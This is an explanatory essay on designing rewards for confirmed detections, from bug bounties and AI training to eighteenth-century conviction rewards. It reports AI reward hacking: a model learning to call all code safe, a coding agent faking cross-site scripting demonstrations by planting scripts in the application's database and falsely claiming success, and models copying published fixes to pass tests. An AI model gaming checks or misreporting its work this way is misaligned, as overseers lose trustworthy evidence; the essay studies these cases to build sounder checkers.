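# Paying for confirmed detections and charging for false alarms: how to design the reward

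## What a detection reward pays for, and why unchecked flags are a poor measure

A detection reward is a payment for finding something rare and hidden, such as a software flaw, a fraudulent claim, a case of disease or an error in a proof. A person or an AI system (the reporter) looks through many items and flags those that seem to contain it. The checker is the person, test or model that decides whether a flag is right. The programme is whoever sets and pays the reward, and the bounty is what it pays for a confirmed flag.

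Software companies run some of the best-known schemes. Google pays outsiders who privately report security flaws in its products, and in 2025 it paid more than 700 of them a total of over $17 million, according to Google (2026). On 1 October 2026, its programme for open-source software stopped taking reports of product flaws. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

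Developers who train AI systems face a similar problem. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained a small language model to find security flaws in C and C++ code, rewarding it with an automatic score instead of money. Under one scoring rule, the model ended up calling nearly all code safe.

The training method was reinforcement learning (RL). Developers give the model a problem, let it produce several answers, and pass each answer to a reward function, a rule or program that scores it with a number. An update then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This happens over thousands of problems. Only the score affects the update, so training strengthens whatever raises the score, including shortcuts that the developers never thought of, which are usually called reward hacking. The score is also a stand-in for what the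 developers want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the example of rewards for writing code, which rely on a limited set of tests and not on whether the program is fully correct.

### The four outcomes, and a worked example

For each item, the reporter either raises a flag or stays silent, and the item either is a real case or is not. This gives four possible outcomes: flagging a real case (a right flag, or true positive), flagging an item that is not one (a false alarm, or false positive), staying silent on a real case (a miss, or false negative) and staying silent on an item that is not one (a right silence, or true negative).

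The base rate is the share of all items that are real cases. Recall is the share of real cases that the reporter flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. When real cases are rare, a reporter with high recall and few mistakes can still have low precision.

Take 100,000 items, of which 1% are real cases. The reporter catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
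|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 right flags | 100 misses | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 4,950 false alarms | 94,050 right silences | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90%. Precision is 900 divided by 5,850, or about 15%, so more than five flags in six are wrong. Precision is low because the 5% error rate applies to a group 99 times as large as the group of real cases.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. Write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless items that the reporter wrongly flags. Then:

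precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The same reporter has a precision of about 95% when the base rate is 50%, but below 2% when the base rate is 0.1%. A test on a balanced sample therefore gives little idea of how many flags will be wrong in use.

Fixing this requires a very low f, which is hard to achieve. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited it and put most machine-learning detectors at roughly one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions near one per thousand. In the example, a rate of one per hundred would raise precision to 48%, and one per thousand would raise it to 90%.

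*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same effect in tools that watch AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken them over. Given an attacked run and a harmless run, one tool scored the attacked run higher about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs and the alarm was set to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless run mattered as much as the base rate, since several detectors flagged harmless runs designed to be difficult more often than ordinary ones. The problem is not universal, as one simple detector kept its precision above half at the 2% rate, but a precision figure is hard to interpret without a description of the runs it was measured on.

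A model can also raise many false alarms without acting in bad faith. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) ran several models on a version of FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, for which they listed two known flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions tested.

### Three ways to pay

Suppose the programme can award points under one of three rules. It can give one point for every flag. It can give one point for agreeing with a label, meaning a stored answer of "real" or "not real" for each item, and take one away for disagreeing. Or it can give one point only for each confirmed detection. The table shows the total under each rule over the 100,000 items for a reporter who flags everything, for the reporter in the example, and for one who never flags anything. These totals assume that labels and checks are always correct.

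| Payment rule | Flag everything | Reporter in the example | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per flag | 100,000 | 5,850 | 0 |
| 1 point for agreeing with the label, minus 1 for disagreeing | −98,000 | 89,900 | 98,000 |
| 1 point per confirmed detection | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |

When inspectors are paid for every flag, their best strategy is to flag everything, so the flags don't show which items are real. Few programmes would pay this way on purpose, but a manager who ranks inspectors by the number of reports they file creates a similar incentive.

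Paying for agreement with the true answer discourages flagging when real cases are rare. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses this kind of reward to train a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests. The model gets +1 when its yes or no matches the test result and −1 when it does not. Under the same rule, in a pool with 1% real cases, a reporter who never flags is right 99% of the time and scores higher than the reporter who found 900 of the real cases. This happens because each of the second reporter's flags has a 15% chance of being right, so it loses more than it earns on average.

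A skilled reporter could score higher than one who flags nothing by flagging only the items that are more likely real than not. But every item with a less than even chance of being real would then go unreported, even though a 40% chance of a serious security flaw is surely worth an hour of an engineer's time. The rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are.

Equal rewards for correct flags and correct silences can push a model towards silence even when flaws are not rare. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this in *VULPO* using balanced data, with each flawed piece of code paired with its repaired version, and misses went up. Calling code safe is easier than finding the specific flaw in it, so it earns reward more reliably. The collapse in *From SFT to RL* had the same cause. The rule there rewarded naming the correct type of flaw, and the model took the shortcut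 of predicting "safe".

A reporter can also agree with a label by luck. When Li and colleagues rewarded a plain yes-or-no match instead, the model was worse after RL than before, which they attributed to rewarding correct guesses based on faulty reasoning. Such guesses are common. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues examined 5,527 answers in which a model had correctly called flawed code flawed. By their percentages, only about a third identified the actual cause. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a model that grades proofs, which could earn full reward for the right grade while inventing errors.

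Paying for each confirmed detection deals with much of this. Reporters earn nothing for silence or a wrong flag, and a proper check tests whether they found the actual flaw. The nearest test in AI training comes from Li and colleagues, who had a second language model compare each answer with the known facts about the flaw. They measured the share of code pairs in which the model found the flaw in the bad version and cleared the repaired one. It was about 15% after preliminary training on worked examples. RL with rewards based on checking the reasoning raised it to 21%, while their reproduction of an earlier method, which rewards the correct yes or no label, reached under 12%. The better reward also covered correctly clearing repaired code, so it was not quite a pure bounty, but the result is still good evidence that checking what the model found works better than matching labels.

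The bottom row of the table shows that the reward still favours flagging everything, which earns 1,000 points while careful work earns 900, because the sender loses nothing for false alarms. Writing a credible report used to take enough work to discourage them, but now it takes almost none. Elastic, a software company with its own bounty programme, estimates that submitting a report costs almost nothing, while assessing a typical one takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, the 5,850 flags in the example would take between 2,925 and 5,850 hours to check. A reporter who flagged all 100,000 items would add 100 real finds and raise the checking time to at least 50,000 hours.

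### Why rare cases are hard to reward

When real cases are rare, the model also has few examples to learn from. If a training step uses 32 items and 1% of items are real cases, nearly three steps in four contain no real case, and the model can only be rewarded or penalised for what it does with harmless ones. Learning is slower still when the real cases are hard. A common form of RL, used in both studies by Li and colleagues, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every answer fails, all have the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that finds a certain flaw once in 20 attempts, with eight attempts per step, would learn nothing about that flaw in about two steps out of three. Li and colleagues saw signs of this. Their data leaned heavily towards very hard cases, and ordering the training from easy to hard brought no gain, probably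 because the model rarely got the later problems right.

Checking also takes longer per confirmed detection when the target is rare. In the example, the checker reviews 6.5 flags for each confirmed detection, which would take between three and six and a half hours at Elastic's rates. Computer Weekly reported that fewer than one in 20 reports to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, was real in 2025.

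A programme that checks only flags can calculate precision, since it sees 900 confirmed and 4,950 rejected. It cannot calculate recall, because the 100 missed cases are among 94,150 items that nobody has examined. If confirmed detections fell to 450 next year, the programme could not tell whether the items had become safer or the reporter had become careless. Training data can have the same problem, because a "harmless" label on an unexamined item may only mean that nobody has looked for a flaw. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues therefore did not use the code that a software project leaves unchanged around a repair as harmless examples, because it might hold flaws that nobody had found yet.

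### Cost, delay and silence

The obvious remedy is to check every flag and penalize the wrong ones, but thorough checks take time from the same people who repair the flaws, and quick checks let lucky guesses through. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires a report to include a working demonstration of the attack, which moves some of the work to the sender. Reports in categories that GitHub has already ruled out may also hurt the sender's reputation score.

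Checks also take time, and the reporter isn't paid until they are done. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the security researcher Shubham Shah complained that companies now take far longer to review genuine reports, which breaks the feedback that keeps good researchers interested. Delays also cause problems in AI training, because a score that arrives after the training run has ended can't affect the training.

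The most serious risk is that honest reporters stop reporting. After a decade of contributing, Shah no longer expected to send original research to certain programmes. Apple limited how many reports one researcher could have open at once, to reduce junk reports. The limit blocked a genuine report from the Italian firm Bynario about a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted the firm to review the report by hand, according to HotHardware's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*.

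A carelessly set charge for false alarms can do the same damage, because the size of the charge relative to the bounty determines how sure a reporter must be before a flag is worth raising. With a bounty of one point and a charge of one point per false alarm, the reporter in the example loses 4,050 points instead of earning 900. A person in that position would flag only the surest cases or quit, and the programme could lose most of the 900 finds. Training can likewise make a model flag few cases or none.

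## Choosing what counts as independent confirmation

A programme that pays only for confirmed detections will pay anyone who can satisfy the checker, including a reporter who can produce convincing evidence for a case that isn't real.

A checker can mistakenly confirm a false alarm (a wrongful acceptance) or turn down a right flag (a wrongful rejection). Since false alarms usually outnumber right flags, even a low rate of wrongful acceptance matters. In the earlier example, with 900 right flags and 4,950 false alarms, a checker that accepts 5% of the false alarms would confirm about 250 of them. These wrongful acceptances also affect how large the bounty and the charge should be.

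### Five kinds of confirmation

A reproducible demonstration is a set of steps that makes the problem happen again, such as an input that crashes the software. GitHub, for example, requires a working attack. The programme can rerun the steps in minutes, but this method works only for problems with a visible effect, and the programme will reject a correct report from someone who can't trigger the flaw.

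Experts can judge flaws that no test can trigger, such as a gap in a proof. But they are slow and expensive, and a well-written false report can mislead them.

Courts and agencies can demand documents and question witnesses. Their standard of proof is high, so many true accusations never lead to a finding. They are also slow, which is why whistleblower programmes can take years to pay.

A later action, such as a software team repairing the flaw, can also serve as confirmation. A repair is hard for outsiders to fake because someone else has to make it. But the lack of a repair is weak evidence that a flag was wrong. Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (*RECEIPT*, 2026) demonstrated 24 previously unknown flaws in web applications and reported them all to the maintainers, who had acknowledged 12 by the time of writing. A programme that waited for acknowledgement would have paid for half of them so far.

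Finally, the programme can ask another AI model for a verdict. This costs little and takes seconds or minutes, but the second model may overlook the same things as the reporter.

| Kind of confirmation | Independence from the reporter | Difficulty of faking | Typical wrongful acceptance | Typical wrongful rejection | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible demonstration | High on the programme's own clean copy, low on a system the reporter controls | High on a clean copy | An effect that no real attacker could cause | A real flaw that the reporter can't trigger | Cheap after set-up; minutes |
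| Expert's judgement | High, unless the expert has a stake | Medium | A plausible but wrong report | An unfamiliar or badly explained find | Expensive; an hour of work, often after a long queue |
| Court or agency finding | High for the decision, often low for the evidence | High, except through false testimony | A wrongful conviction | A true case with too little proof | Very expensive; months or years |
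| Later action, such as a fix | High | High for outsiders | A repair made as a precaution | A real problem that nobody has time to fix | Free to the programme; weeks to years |
| Verdict from another model | Uncertain | Low to medium | A persuasive error | A valid find that the model doesn't expect | Very cheap; seconds or minutes |

Programmes can combine these. A cheap demonstration can filter the reports, for instance, so that experts only judge how serious the surviving ones are.

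### When the reporter can fake the demonstration

Lyu and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find cross-site scripting flaws in web applications. These flaws let an attacker plant a script in an application so that it runs in another user's browser. The researchers gave the agent each application's source code, a command line and all the passwords. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with a budget of $20 per application.

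The study used 27 applications to compare five ways of checking the agent's reports. Each row of the table adds one safeguard to the row above, except that the browser check replaces the agent's own judgement.

| What a report had to pass | Reports accepted | Real flaws | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgement | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A script runs in a real browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
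| The same, on a clean copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The same, with limits on what the demonstration can do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| The same, with separate attacker and victim accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

When the agent judged its own work, it often sent a script to the application, saw the text of the script in the page that came back, and reported success although the script had never run. It also found few real flaws, because it stopped searching once it wrongly believed it had succeeded.

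The browser check ruled out that mistake, but precision fell to 9%. Real finds rose from 5 to 10, while false reports rose from 6 to 101. The agent now had a clear signal to aim for and enough access to produce it without exploiting a real flaw. It often wrote its script directly into the application's database or files, which an outside attacker could not do. The check then recorded a success when the browser ran the script.

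The same thing can happen with any check that looks for an effect. The effect is good evidence of a flaw only if the reporter has no easier way to cause it than exploiting the flaw. Lyu and colleagues did not train the agent on the results, so this happened without any RL reward.

The other safeguards removed the easier ways to cheat one at a time. *RECEIPT*, the system that combines them all, replays each demonstration on a fresh copy of the application that the agent has never touched, so earlier tampering has no effect. The attacker's half of the demonstration can only send web requests. The victim's half is limited to ordinary actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, so the agent can't put a script straight into the victim's browser.

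Most of the accepted reports were still false at that point because they relied on powers that a real attacker would not have. Some applications deliberately let administrators add scripts, so adding one from an administrator's account shows no flaw. *RECEIPT* therefore uses the project's security documents to define in advance who the attacker and the victim are. It changes the passwords of more privileged accounts and accepts a report only if the script runs in the victim's browser and returns a secret code created for that attempt.

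Fourteen correct reports out of 14 is a small sample, and the true precision could still be about 80%. The wider results are more convincing. On the full set of 50 applications, which included these 27, all 30 accepted reports were real, compared with 10 of 27 when the agent judged itself. In 45 further tests on applications with a known flaw, no false report got through. Because the safeguards came in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would achieve alone.

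This strictness may also exclude some real finds. In those 45 tests, the system confirmed the known flaw only 16 times. Lyu and colleagues attribute the misses to the agent's search. In some cases it never found the flaw, and in others it identified a possible flaw but could not build a demonstration that passed. Under a bounty, a human reporter who correctly suspected a flaw but could not build a passing demonstration would earn nothing.

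People still have to choose the attacker's role, and a wrong choice would let false reports through. The method also needs a new signal for each type of flaw. For instance, to test whether an attacker can read forbidden files, a programme could plant a file containing an unguessable code and check whether the attacker can return it.

### Checking that it is the right flaw

A genuine effect can also come from the wrong cause. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes this problem in training a model to reproduce known security flaws. The model receives a software project and a description of one flaw, and must build an input that triggers it. Large projects in C and C++ can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the model triggered the described flaw.

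The team uses the report from a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs and records what went wrong and where. A new input earns the reward only if its crash matches the original report in error type and in the function within the project where the error occurred. A simple text comparison checks this, so the check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same crash report. The task description comes from the same sanitizer report, so it identifies the exact flaw the model has to trigger.

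The team considered two other checks. One, an existing method, runs the input on the program before and after the repair and accepts the input if only the old version crashes. But if the repair was incomplete, a correct input still crashes the new version and fails the check. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. The team rejected the other check, a language model judge, because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs. The team does use model judges for open-ended work such as visual design, so its objection applies to tasks where an exact check is possible.

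Matching the type and place of a crash is probably not perfect either. Two different flaws could cause the same type of error in the same function, and one flaw could cause crashes in several places. The method also needs a known flaw to compare against, so it suits training on old flaws but can't confirm a new one.

### When tests accept wrong answers

Many AI training rewards rely on software tests, which are also a form of demonstration. Random errors in a reward tend to average out over training, but a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong programs every time and so keeps rewarding them.

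Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and analysis fixed before the results came in. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write short Python programs for 250 tasks. In one group of runs, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The groups were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 training steps.

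About 15% of the answers that earned a reward under the original tests failed the larger set of tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and found that 48% were actually wrong, which is about 7% of all rewarded answers. The uncertainty range for the 48% figure was wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors clustered in certain tasks.

Most of the others failed because of problems with the larger set of tests. One task was to find the longest run of capital letters in a text. Its stored answers came from a faulty solution, so 48 of its 102 tests required wrong answers. Zhang's first count of truly wrong answers was 69%, and it fell to 60% and then 48% as more faults in the tests were found. Treating the stricter of two checkers as the truth can therefore overstate the other's errors.

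The wrong answers seem to predate training. They made up about the same share of the rewarded answers at the start and end of training, and untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Follow-up runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in that share, although the data for one model could have missed a modest rise.

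The weak tests did little damage to the model's ability. On new tasks, the group with the larger test set did 0.2 percentage points better, and Zhang could rule out a gap above 0.75 points with reasonable confidence. But the group with the weak tests scored 8.4 points higher in training, so a developer watching only that score would have overestimated the model's progress.

These results may not carry over to more capable systems. Zhang's model wrote short programs and had no access to the tests, while the agent in the *RECEIPT* experiments could change the application it was attacking. A checker that is good enough for Zhang's model may fail badly with the *RECEIPT* agent.

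The experiment also suggests that weak tests can be found before training, with little compute. Zhang took 16 answers per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. On tasks whose tests looked weak in this check, 46% of rewarded answers later failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of these cases.

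### Asking another model

Besides giving unstable verdicts, model judges may be less reliable on programs they wrote themselves. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the weak tests. When shown one correct and one wrong program from the small model, DeepSeek ranked the correct one higher 89% of the time and MiMo 79%. On their own programs, the figures fell to 62% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

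When Zhang had each model judge the other's work, neither did clearly better than the model that had produced it, and all the results were between 59% and 64%. The stronger models' errors seem to have been hard to spot whichever of the two was judging. The study covered only two models and one collection of short tasks, so it doesn't show how model judges perform in general. Still, a programme should not assume that a verdict is reliable just because it comes from a different company's model.

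Model judges are more reliable when they can compare an answer with known facts, as in *VULPO*. Without such facts, a programme may need to check the judge's claims as well.

### Rewards for convictions in eighteenth-century London

False confirmation long predates software. From 1692 the English state paid £40 to people who caught a highway robber and prosecuted the case to a conviction. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752, it paid another £100 if the robbery was in or around London. An artisan family spent about £40 a year, so the combined reward would cover its expenses for more than three years. But seven people typically split a reward.

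At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, a jury's verdict served as the confirmation. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, found that £40 rewards followed about 95% of full convictions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking. A conviction for a lesser offence earned nothing.

The rewards seem to have increased prosecutions, as the government wanted. Courts tried over two-thirds more people for highway robbery when the £100 reward was in force. But the government offered the reward when it thought robberies were rising, so a real rise in robberies may explain part of the increase. Between 1720 and 1751, 53% of those tried for highway robbery at the Old Bailey were convicted of the full offence, compared with an average of 33% for all offences.

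The money also attracted thief-takers, private individuals who caught criminals for payment, and some of them arranged the crimes themselves. In July 1754 Stephen McDaniel's gang got two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob one of its own members on the road at Deptford. The gang then gave evidence against them, and the court sentenced both to death. Joseph Cox, the local high constable, uncovered the plot in time to save them. According to *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, a 1755 pamphlet, a porter named Joshua Kidden was hanged for a highway robbery on false evidence from McDaniel and other thief-takers.

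The jurors had no share in the reward, but they relied on witnesses who did, and having several witnesses helps little if all of them are paid for the same verdict. The browser check failed in much the same way. Although it ran separately from the agent, it relied on an application that the agent could alter.

The courts did better against John Waller, who worked alone and repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery between 1730 and 1732. Several juries acquitted the men he accused, and judges who doubted his evidence reprieved all but one of the few condemned to death.

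Historians disagree about how common such fraud was. Ruth Paley considers it endemic among thief-takers. Clayton and Shoemaker see little evidence of widespread corruption outside the famous scandals, and note that 91.5% of the recipients they traced between 1728 and 1733 appeared in the reward records of only one court session. They accept that nobody can now count the corrupt cases. A successful frame-up looks like any other conviction in the records, and a programme that only counts its confirmations likewise can't tell how many were fabricated.

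Parliament abolished the rewards in 1818 out of concern about perjury and juries' growing reluctance to convict. If a checker stops trusting paid reporters, the honest ones are harmed too.

### Questions to ask of a proposed checker

Before relying on a checker, a programme should be able to answer these questions:

- Could the reporter have produced the evidence without a real case? This includes anyone who shares the payment. If so, the programme should repeat the demonstration on a system that the reporter can't change, or look for evidence from someone with no stake in the result.
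- How often does it accept wrong flags and reject right ones? The programme can test this with cases whose answers it already knows. Where two checkers disagree, a person should look at the case before deciding which one is wrong.
- Does the same flag always get the same verdict? For its coding tasks, Xiaomi's team reran the tests eight times and kept only tasks with stable results.
- What happens to a flag that the checker can't decide? A reporter who can't build a demonstration might still be right, so there should be a way to send promising cases to an expert.
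- How does it treat duplicates? Six of the 30 flaws that *RECEIPT* confirmed on current software were already known but still unrepaired. A programme may reasonably refuse to pay twice, but a duplicate is still a correct flag.
- Does it matter how the reporter got the answer? Some of Xiaomi's models passed coding tests by downloading a newer version of the software and copying the published repair. The tests showed that the repair worked and could not show that the model had worked it out.
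- What happens to real finds that are out of scope? In six of the 45 tests on known flaws, the agent missed the flaw that the researchers had chosen but found a different real one. Xiaomi's crash check would give no reward for such a find. That makes sense in an exercise with a set target, but a company would want to hear about the other flaw.
- What about finds that are real but harmless? A script that runs only in the attacker's own browser is real enough, but it threatens nobody else. A demonstration shows that something happens, and someone still has to judge how much it matters. Lyu and colleagues rated the severity of each confirmed flaw by hand.

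A checker that can only return "confirmed" or "rejected" will group duplicates, out-of-scope finds and harmless finds with false alarms. Recording separately whether the flag was right and whether it qualifies for payment is better, because the programme can then refuse a bounty for a correct flag without charging the reporter for a false alarm.

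## Setting the bounty and the false-alarm charge

A programme with a good checker still has to set the bounty for a confirmed detection and the charge for a false alarm. The right charge depends on the bounty, the cost of preparing and checking a flag, and the value of a real find.

### When a flag is worth sending

Suppose a reporter thinks a flag has probability p of being right. Preparing it costs c, in working time or computing. The bounty is B, the charge is F, and for now the checker makes no mistakes. On average the reporter gains:

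p × B − (1 − p) × F − c

This is above zero when:

p > (F + c) / (B + F)

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which sending a flag pays.

Without a charge, the threshold is c / B. If the bounty is $1,000 and a credible report takes a day of work worth $300, the threshold is 30%, and a sensible reporter will test a suspicion before writing it up. Now suppose an AI model prepares the report for $1. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, at which $1 pays for reading 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) and writing 20,000. At $1 a report, the threshold falls to 0.1%. In the earlier example 1% of items were real cases, so even an item picked at random would be well worth flagging.

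Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other companies, reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) connect this surge with AI tools in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*.

### When a flag is worth receiving

The programme has its own threshold. Let V be the value of a real find, K the cost of checking a flag, and H any extra harm from a false alarm, such as a needless repair. Leaving the bounty aside, the programme gains p × V − K − (1 − p) × H on average, so a flag is worth receiving when:

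p > (K + H) / (V + H)

OpenAI's code-review team uses the same balance to decide which comments its automatic reviewer should make. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) multiply the chance that a comment is correct by the cost it would save. They then subtract the cost of human verification, and the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the comment is wrong. They put precision ahead of recall because people stop using a noisy tool, and H should include that loss of trust. They also note that a correct comment can be a nuisance, such as one about a typo in someone's private research notebook. In that case V is smaller than K, so the flag isn't worth checking even if it is certain to be correct.

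If a real find is worth $10,000, a check costs $500 and false alarms do no further harm, the programme's threshold is 5%. At that precision, it checks 20 flags for each real find. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of a confirmed finding by dividing the total cost of generating and checking all the candidates by the number that turn out to be genuine. Here that comes to $20 for generating the flags and $10,000 for checking them. The reporter pays only the $20, so some charge is needed.

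### Matching the two thresholds

Write t for the programme's threshold. The reporter's threshold will equal t if the charge is:

F = (t × B − c) / (1 − t)

With t at 5%, a bounty of $1,000 and a preparation cost of $1, the charge is $49 divided by 0.95, or about $52.

This small charge changes which strategy earns more in the earlier example. Without it, flagging everything would earn $900,000 after preparation costs, slightly more than the careful reporter's $894,000. The charge turns that $900,000 into a $4.2 million loss, while the careful reporter still earns about $637,000.

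With a $1,000 bounty, charging the sender of a false alarm the full $500 cost of the check would raise the reporting threshold to 33%. Reporters would then withhold a flag with a 20% chance of being right, even though it is worth $1,500 to the programme on average after the cost of the check. A $500 charge gives the right threshold only if the bounty is about $9,500. As a rule of thumb, when false alarms do no extra harm and preparing a flag takes little work, the charge should be about the same fraction of the checking cost as the bounty is of the find's value. In this example, both are roughly a tenth.

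These calculations treat the bounty as a transfer, which moves money without using up resources. A company watching its budget would count it as a cost, as Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) do in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. A real find is then worth only $9,000 to the company, which raises its threshold to 5.6% and the matching charge to $58. If the company also keeps the charges it collects, the threshold drops back to about 5%.

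The difference is small here but grows with the bounty. With a $5,000 bounty, a company that counted the bounty as a cost and did not keep the charges would want only flags with at least a 10% chance of being right. That may save the company money but harm its users. As Oyama and colleagues argue, saving a bounty does not benefit society as a whole, whereas an attack through an unreported flaw does damage.

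### What checker errors do to the incentives

Suppose the checker accepts a fraction a of false flags and rejects a fraction r of correct ones. The chance that it accepts a flag is then p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a, and flagging is profitable on average when this chance is greater than (F + c) / (B + F).

A reporter who invents a flag knows that p is zero, so the flag's chance of acceptance is a. With a bounty of $1,000 and a charge of $52, inventing flags is profitable if the checker accepts more than 5% of them. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) reach an equivalent condition for people who report their employers. A false report is profitable when the odds of wrongful acceptance exceed the sanction divided by the reward.

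Some checkers used in AI training have error rates far above that limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from studies of automatic checkers. The table applies the prices above to three of the paper's examples, all of which check answers to problems rather than flaw reports.

| Checker | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects right answers | Average gain from a fabricated flag | Average gain from a flag that is certainly right |
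|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | −$53 | $999 |
| Fixed rules, on maths problems | 0% | 10.4% | −$53 | $890 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | 2.0% | 39.2% | −$32 | $587 |
| A language model, on the same maths problems as the fixed rules | 33.6% | 16.2% | $300 | $829 |

With the language model as checker, anyone could earn $300 per invented flag. The programme would have to raise the charge from $52 to about $564 to make reporters again hold back flags with less than a 5% chance of being right. People who invent flags can also choose the ones most likely to pass, so the checker's average error rate probably understates the problem.

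Wrongful rejection mainly reduces what honest people earn. With AceMath, the reporting threshold hardly moves, but someone certain of a find loses about 40% of the expected payment. Oyama and colleagues describe a real case in which GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys and received no bounty because the reviewers wanted proof that it could have obtained only by carrying out an attack. In their model, the risk of rejection works like an extra cost of taking part, and researchers leave when their expected earnings no longer cover it.

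Under a stricter standard of proof, a checker accepts fewer false reports but rejects more true ones. In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, nobody reports if the standard is too strict, and employees accuse guilty and innocent firms alike if it is too lax. Only a more accurate checker reduces both kinds of error at once.

The same error rates can matter less in AI training. Gupta and Joshi explain that random checker errors shrink the learning signal to 1 − a − r of its full strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this effect and finds that training improves the AI when this number is positive and makes it worse when it is negative. The number is 0.59 for AceMath and 0.50 for the language model, so an AI could still learn to solve problems from either checker, but more slowly.

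Training has that tolerance because it compares answers with one another, and a constant rate of wrongful acceptance raises all their scores equally. A bounty hunter instead compares sending a flag with doing nothing. If a model in training can also stay silent for a score of zero, fabricated flags will score better than silence under the same condition that makes them profitable for a bounty hunter. This applies only to random errors, not to ones that a model can learn to trigger.

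### Why the size of the payments matters too

Multiplying both the bounty and the charge by ten barely changes the reporting threshold. Each charge in this table produces a 5% threshold when the preparation cost is $1.

| Bounty | Charge | Average gain at a 1% chance of being right | At 5% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4 | −$4 | $0 | $47 |
| $1,000 | $52 | −$42 | $0 | $473 |
| $10,000 | $525 | −$421 | $0 | $4,736 |

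The ratio of charge to bounty therefore determines which flags reporters send, and the size of the payments determines how hard they look. The hours spent searching are already gone when a reporter decides whether to send a flag, but they matter when the reporter decides whether to start searching. Suppose a researcher values an hour at $100 and would need 30 hours for a 40% chance of finding a flaw that is easy to prove. With a $1,000 bounty, the search brings in $400 on average and costs $3,000. With a $10,000 bounty, it brings in $4,000 on average and is worth doing.

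Google's experience supports this. In July 2024 it raised the top payment for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after. Reviewers marked 4.67 finds a month as exceptional after the change, up from 1.5 before. This was a 211% increase, while the average payment for these finds rose 157%. Google programmes that had not changed their payments saw no significant increase.

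After payments rose, the number of new researchers each month stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and existing researchers shifted towards the most valuable targets. The response was also uneven. Finds rated high or critical in severity rose only 55%, although the average payment for them more than tripled. There were only about 28 exceptional finds in each period, and other events may have contributed to the results. The study has the advantage of ending in 2024, before AI tools for writing reports became common.

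A larger bounty can't replace the charge for false alarms. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, a larger bounty makes people search longer, but without a penalty for invalid reports, they spend no time checking what they find.

A charge without a sufficient bounty can stop people from reporting at all. Buccirossi and colleagues show that when employers can retaliate, nobody reports below a certain reward, whatever the ratio of reward to sanction. Retaliation enters their formula in the same place as the preparation cost c, because the employee suffers it whether or not the report succeeds. Any other fixed cost, such as the time needed to build a demonstration, has the same effect.

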